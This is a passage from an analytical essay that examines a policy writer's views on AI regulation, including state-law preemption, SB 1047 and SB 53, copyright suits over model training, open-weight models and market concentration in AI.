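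The gap is real, but these figures can't show how much of it regulation caused. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all started before 2000, while GDPR took effect in 2018 and the AI Act became law in 2024. European startups also have less venture capital and have to deal with many languages and 27 national legal systems. The legal fragmentation supports one part of Levine's case, because if it holds back European companies, a patchwork of state laws could hold back American ones. But the remedy is uniform rules, which could be strict or light.

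### The case for state laws

Several critics of federal preemption accept that differing state laws cost companies money. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, ran an article whose authors knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. They granted that the combined burden could be costly, especially for smaller firms, but argued that sensible state rules can speed up the adoption of AI by increasing public trust in it. Levine's framework does not account for this possibility, although he reasoned similarly in 2024, when he wrote that businesses would want to be confident that AI models were safe before relying on them.

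Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) also makes a political case, arguing that Republicans and Democrats both have reasons to let states protect consumers from large technology companies. States are often the only ones acting. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Levine's advice to wait and gather information is more attractive if someone else will act when the information comes in.

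Colorado passed an ambitious AI law, heard complaints from businesses and replaced it before it took effect. This is roughly how a "laboratory of democracy" should work, but the state was also facing two lawsuits, one from the federal government, so the change may partly reflect legal pressure.

### What Levine wanted from Washington

Levine's clearest advice to the federal government is in a 2024 American Action Forum comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments*, which he wrote with Danny Doherty. They recommended that NIST, which writes voluntary technical standards, offer flexible guidance that built on methods companies already used. For example, NIST could help people identify AI-generated images by drawing on Google's SynthID watermark and the C2PA standard, which records where a file came from and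 how it has changed.

They also wanted to separate two kinds of testing that people often call "red-teaming". One would look for weaknesses in a system's security, privacy and intellectual property protections. The other, which they called "AI testing", would check whether the system produced safe output and worked properly. They suggested that developers share their findings, as banks do through an industry group that circulates cyberattack warnings.

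They wanted NIST to leave the main decisions on liability to Congress and the courts, though they thought the person who prompted the model would probably be responsible for unlawful content. In the American Action Forum's *Federal AI Action*, Levine mentioned a recent deepfake of Biden's voice telling New Hampshire voters to stay home, but still advised NIST to wait. He favoured common standards with allies but was wary of copying the EU.

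The comment shows that Levine saw a use for federal guidance on AI safety, at least when it was voluntary. He thought clear standards would encourage investment. The comment leaves unclear whether he would support a binding federal law that displaced state laws.

### The fight over preemption

The Cato paper came out during a fight over that question, but Levine didn't mention the fight. In May 2025 the House had passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state laws aimed at AI for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Supporters in the Senate renamed the ban a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

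President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

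In 2024, Levine opposed making the FTC a digital regulator. Under this draft, the FTC could help decide which state AI laws survive, which would give it some of the power he objected to. He appears to have published nothing about the draft.

Congress has moved from seeking a plain ban on state AI laws towards offering federal rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued that displacing state laws would take a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

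In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. In exchange, the largest developers would undergo ongoing assessments by licensed outside organisations, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

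Levine appears to have taken no public position on the moratorium, the executive order or any of these bills. The Cato paper explains how Congress could replace conflicting state laws but doesn't recommend a particular federal law. His reasoning doesn't show which measures he would support either. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would prevent some of the conflicts between states that he warned about, but its assessments and emergency powers are also advance regulation and have opportunity costs.

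The bill may also change in a way that makes it less useful to him. In November 2026 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. California could then go further than Congress, and companies would still have a reason to design their products around California's rules.

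## Who gains from AI regulation: large firms, copyright holders and open models

Levine also worries that small companies might be unable to afford to comply with even a single national AI law. In the Cato paper, he argued that AI regulation tends to protect the largest developers from competition. He also warned that copyright could give publishers, studios and record labels control over how developers train their models.

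### Audits and impact assessments

Levine expected regulatory capture in AI to take two main forms. In the first, large AI companies and firms that sell compliance services would benefit from audits and algorithmic impact assessments, at the expense of startups and open-source developers. In the second, groups of workers who feared automation would win laws limiting the use of AI. He accepted that oversight can be useful, but thought companies with big legal departments gain an advantage as requirements get more complicated.

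This argument combines regulatory capture with compliance costs. Capture requires someone to influence the regulator, but even an honest regulator can hurt small companies by accident if an audit costs about the same for every company. Levine gives no example of a captured AI regulator, so his case rests mostly on compliance costs.

Suppose audits and assessments cost every developer $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on them. A startup with $10 million in revenue would spend 20%, which could use up its budget for new products. Volunteers who give their model away would have no revenue to cover the cost.

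The result depends on every firm having to comply. If the law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the startup would pay nothing and the law would slightly favour the startup. GDPR covers small firms too, and large firms gained market share under it, at least for a while.

### SB 1047

Levine's example was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

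Levine wrote that many people in the technology industry opposed the bill because of the burden on smaller developers. He cited an interview with Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz and an article in Time by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its uses. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and supports FAI.

Levine doesn't mention that the bill's thresholds exempted small developers. A company that can spend $100 million on training one model can afford an audit, which would add 2% to that cost at the hypothetical price of $2 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on duties only if it spent at least $10 million on the adaptation. Legislators added that minimum in August 2024, after Midha's interview.

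However, the thresholds don't fully answer the objection for open models. Meta spent heavily on training its Llama models and let others download them. Under SB 1047, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaply adapted versions, even though it couldn't monitor them. Meta might then have kept its best models private, and startups with no duties under the bill could have lost the models they were building on. Levine doesn't spell out this argument, but it supports his conclusion better than the cost of paperwork does.

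Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which also doesn't fit Levine's account well. If it would have protected them from competition, they had a reason to support it. Newsom's reason for vetoing it was almost the opposite of Levine's objection. He worried that a law aimed at the most expensive models would miss smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". SB 53, which he signed that September, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their main obligation is to publish a safety framework, which should cost much less than an annual outside audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, with similar measures in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

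The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that defining frontier models too broadly brings fairly harmless models under the rules. A threshold based only on a fixed number of computing operations would gradually cover smaller companies, because that much computing gets cheaper every year. Adding a revenue or cost threshold helps to prevent this.

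### Copyright and control over training

In his Reason essay, Levine treated copyright lawsuits as the most visible threat to free expression with AI. He wrote that a compulsory licensing system would give rights holders "total control over model training", and that at worst, media companies could also dictate what people did with the finished models.

This misdescribes compulsory licensing. Under a compulsory licence, the owner can't refuse permission, and the law provides a way to set the price. Since 1909, for example, American musicians have been able to record their own version of a published song by paying a set royalty. A similar licence for AI training would cost developers money, but it would remove the veto that rights holders would have if developers needed each owner's consent.

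In a Tech Policy Press article, *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright*, Levine (2025) distinguished compulsory licensing from individual consent and rejected both as technically and economically difficult, if not impossible. Doubts about compulsory licensing have some historical support. Tushnet (2026), in *Panel 6*, recorded the argument that American experience is a reason not to use a levy to deal with AI. The example was a 1992 law that put a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media but largely did not cover computers and the portable music players that people went on to buy.

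Private deals have produced something closer to the control Levine feared. Universal Music sued Udio, whose AI generates songs, and settled in October 2025. Udio agreed to move to a licensed service and stopped letting users download the songs they made, which gave Universal influence over what people could do with the model's output.

Levine wanted Congress to declare that training AI on publicly available data is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also wanted NIST to develop an opt-out for creators modelled on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages web crawlers should avoid. He argued that American developers would otherwise lose ground to China, and noted that DeepSeek had trained on pirated books and other copyrighted material. Levine (2024) had already argued in *To Support AI, Defend the Open Internet and Fair Use* that access to the open web makes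 models more accurate by giving them more varied sources.

The opt-out is the weak part of the plan. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, and an author can't use it to protect copies on other people's websites. If Congress made all such training fair use, an author might have no copyright claim against a developer who ignored the opt-out. Levine doesn't say whether respecting the opt-out would be a condition of the exemption.

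Levine's position has become firmer since he worked at the American Action Forum. In the forum's *Primer*, he and John Belton called copyrighted material critical for AI but said that policymakers must also weigh its owners' interests. The Foundation for American Innovation has promoted legislation, but it also posted a coalition letter, *Generative AI and Copyright*, that asked Congress to leave the matter to the courts.

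### The rights holders' case and the courts

Rights holders think companies whose products depend on their work should pay for it. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner argued that creators shouldn't have to accept their work becoming raw material for someone else's product. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

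Levine replied that generative AI mostly creates new material, and that there was little sign that it hurt the market for human work. He cited a 2023 study in which people rated AI-generated art below human art, but a publisher may choose a worse picture if it is nearly free. He also cited strong bidding at Christie's first AI art auction, which shows that some buyers want AI art. Neither the study nor the auction is strong evidence of what illustrators or session musicians earn.

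American courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied these factors to AI training and reached similar results for different reasons, according to Mass Law Blog.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing works.

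*AI and Copyright Law* (2025), a Foundation for American Innovation paper, argues against this "market dilution" theory, noting that book sales rose 6.5% in 2024. That increase is reassuring about the book market as a whole, but it can't show what sales would have been without AI or which authors lost sales.

In February 2025, a third judge had ruled against an AI developer, Ross Intelligence, holding that it wasn't fair use to copy material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a competing search tool. Wolfe (2026), in *Everybody's Talking About AI*, described the decisions up to that February as mixed. Levine counted at least 39 active lawsuits in March 2025, while R Street Institute's *Hollywood vs. Silicon Valley and the Future of America's AI Leadership* reports more than 70 pending cases.

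Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies of books. Few startups could pay that much, so the settlement shows how copyright could favour large developers. But Alsup's ruling also allowed the company to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, which costs far less than negotiating a licence with every publisher. The ruling therefore gave smaller developers much of what Levine wanted without a new law, though other courts may not follow it.

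### User sovereignty and transparency

In his Reason essay, Levine also drew on the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh, who contrasted early software, such as word processors and browsers, with today's platforms and apps, whose owners control what users can do and may censor users under government pressure. Volokh called for a return to "user sovereignty". Levine used the idea to argue against guardrails on controversial topics, including those companies adopt voluntarily. He wanted models to develop in response to users' preferences.

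On this view, private companies are part of the problem, so less regulation alone wouldn't solve it. Users of a closed chatbot have to accept the developer's restrictions, even ones no law requires. An open-weight model gives users more control, though Levine doesn't make that connection in the essay.

As an alternative to guardrails, Levine suggested that developers be open about how they build their models, including the training data. He didn't say that the law should require this, and in 2026 he criticised the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill that would direct the FTC to set disclosure rules for the largest models. According to a summary at Capitol Releases, companies would have to disclose information about their training data sources, and the bill would protect small deployers and researchers. Levine told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed more about creating "further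 avenues for litigation against the technology itself" than about transparency.

He had a point, since disclosure would help authors find out whom to sue. But authors also need that information to know whether a developer has respected their opt-out. Levine's two positions would be consistent if Congress first made training fair use, because disclosure would then carry less legal risk.

### What Levine has said about open models

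Levine has said very little about open-weight models. The Cato paper names open-source developers among the losers from regulatory capture. It also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether there will be "penalties or safe harbors" for developers that take a more open approach. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Levine appears to have published no fuller statement on open models.

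One possible answer, from R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, is to shield developers from liability to a degree that depends on the risk. But if someone uses a shielded developer's open model to cause harm, the victim can sue only the user, who may have no money.

The competitive case for open models is fairly strong. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes how these models have lowered barriers to entry by letting other developers build AI products at minimal cost. An industry letter published in August by Microsoft (2026) also links open-weight models to wider access and competition, though Microsoft would benefit if more customers ran them on its cloud.

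A startup that builds on an open model still depends on a larger developer to pay for training and keep releasing new versions, and that developer may be Chinese. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* warns that relying more on Chinese models could harm American competitiveness and national security.

### Concentration without regulation

Many people who worry about concentration in AI think it will happen without regulation. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that large technology companies can pick winners through their control of computing, data, models and distribution. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes two ways a company can shut out rivals. It can withhold something they need, such as chips or cloud computing (input foreclosure), or block their route to buyers, for example by favouring its own assistant on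 its operating system (customer foreclosure).

The timing supports this account. A few companies already dominated cloud computing and advanced AI chips before any state regulated frontier models. SB 1047 never became law, and Colorado's original AI law never took effect. The costs also support it, since the hypothetical $2 million audit is a small expense for a developer that spends $100 million on training. The cost of training, rather than the audit, keeps most startups out.

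Others see healthy competition in AI. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025) points to two new entrants, OpenAI and Anthropic, as leaders in AI models. Chilson (2025) expects AI tools to help small teams compete with larger ones, and shares Levine's view that lawmakers should remove old regulatory barriers and avoid new ones. Barnett (2026) doubts claims that generative AI is becoming too concentrated.

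But OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money and computing power from much larger companies. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. The FTC began studying these deals in January 2024, and its staff reported a year later that the labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the deals "quasi-mergers" that let large companies gain influence without formally buying the labs.

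Levine appears to have published nothing on these investments. His former employer, the American Action Forum, published a defence of large companies' role in AI, *“Big Is Bad” Is Bad for AI*, but Jeffrey Westling wrote it.

Defenders say partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies are efficient because the lab's researchers get the data centres they need and the cloud company gets better models. The Mercatus Center stresses in its comments that collaboration can be valuable in AI because fixed costs are high and companies hold complementary assets. ICLE, a law and economics centre, doubts that large platforms will be able to use such partnerships to protect themselves from competition.

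This explains why the companies work together, but it doesn't justify every term of their contracts. An exclusive cloud deal may help an investor recover its costs, but it may also keep the lab's business from rival providers. Anthropic reduced that risk by taking money from two competing cloud companies. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal. Well-known labs can evidently bargain for more freedom, but a smaller lab with one possible investor would find that harder.

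If computing power is the main barrier, relief from audits would do little to help startups train frontier models. It would do more for companies that build products on existing models, if they can still access those models on reasonable terms.
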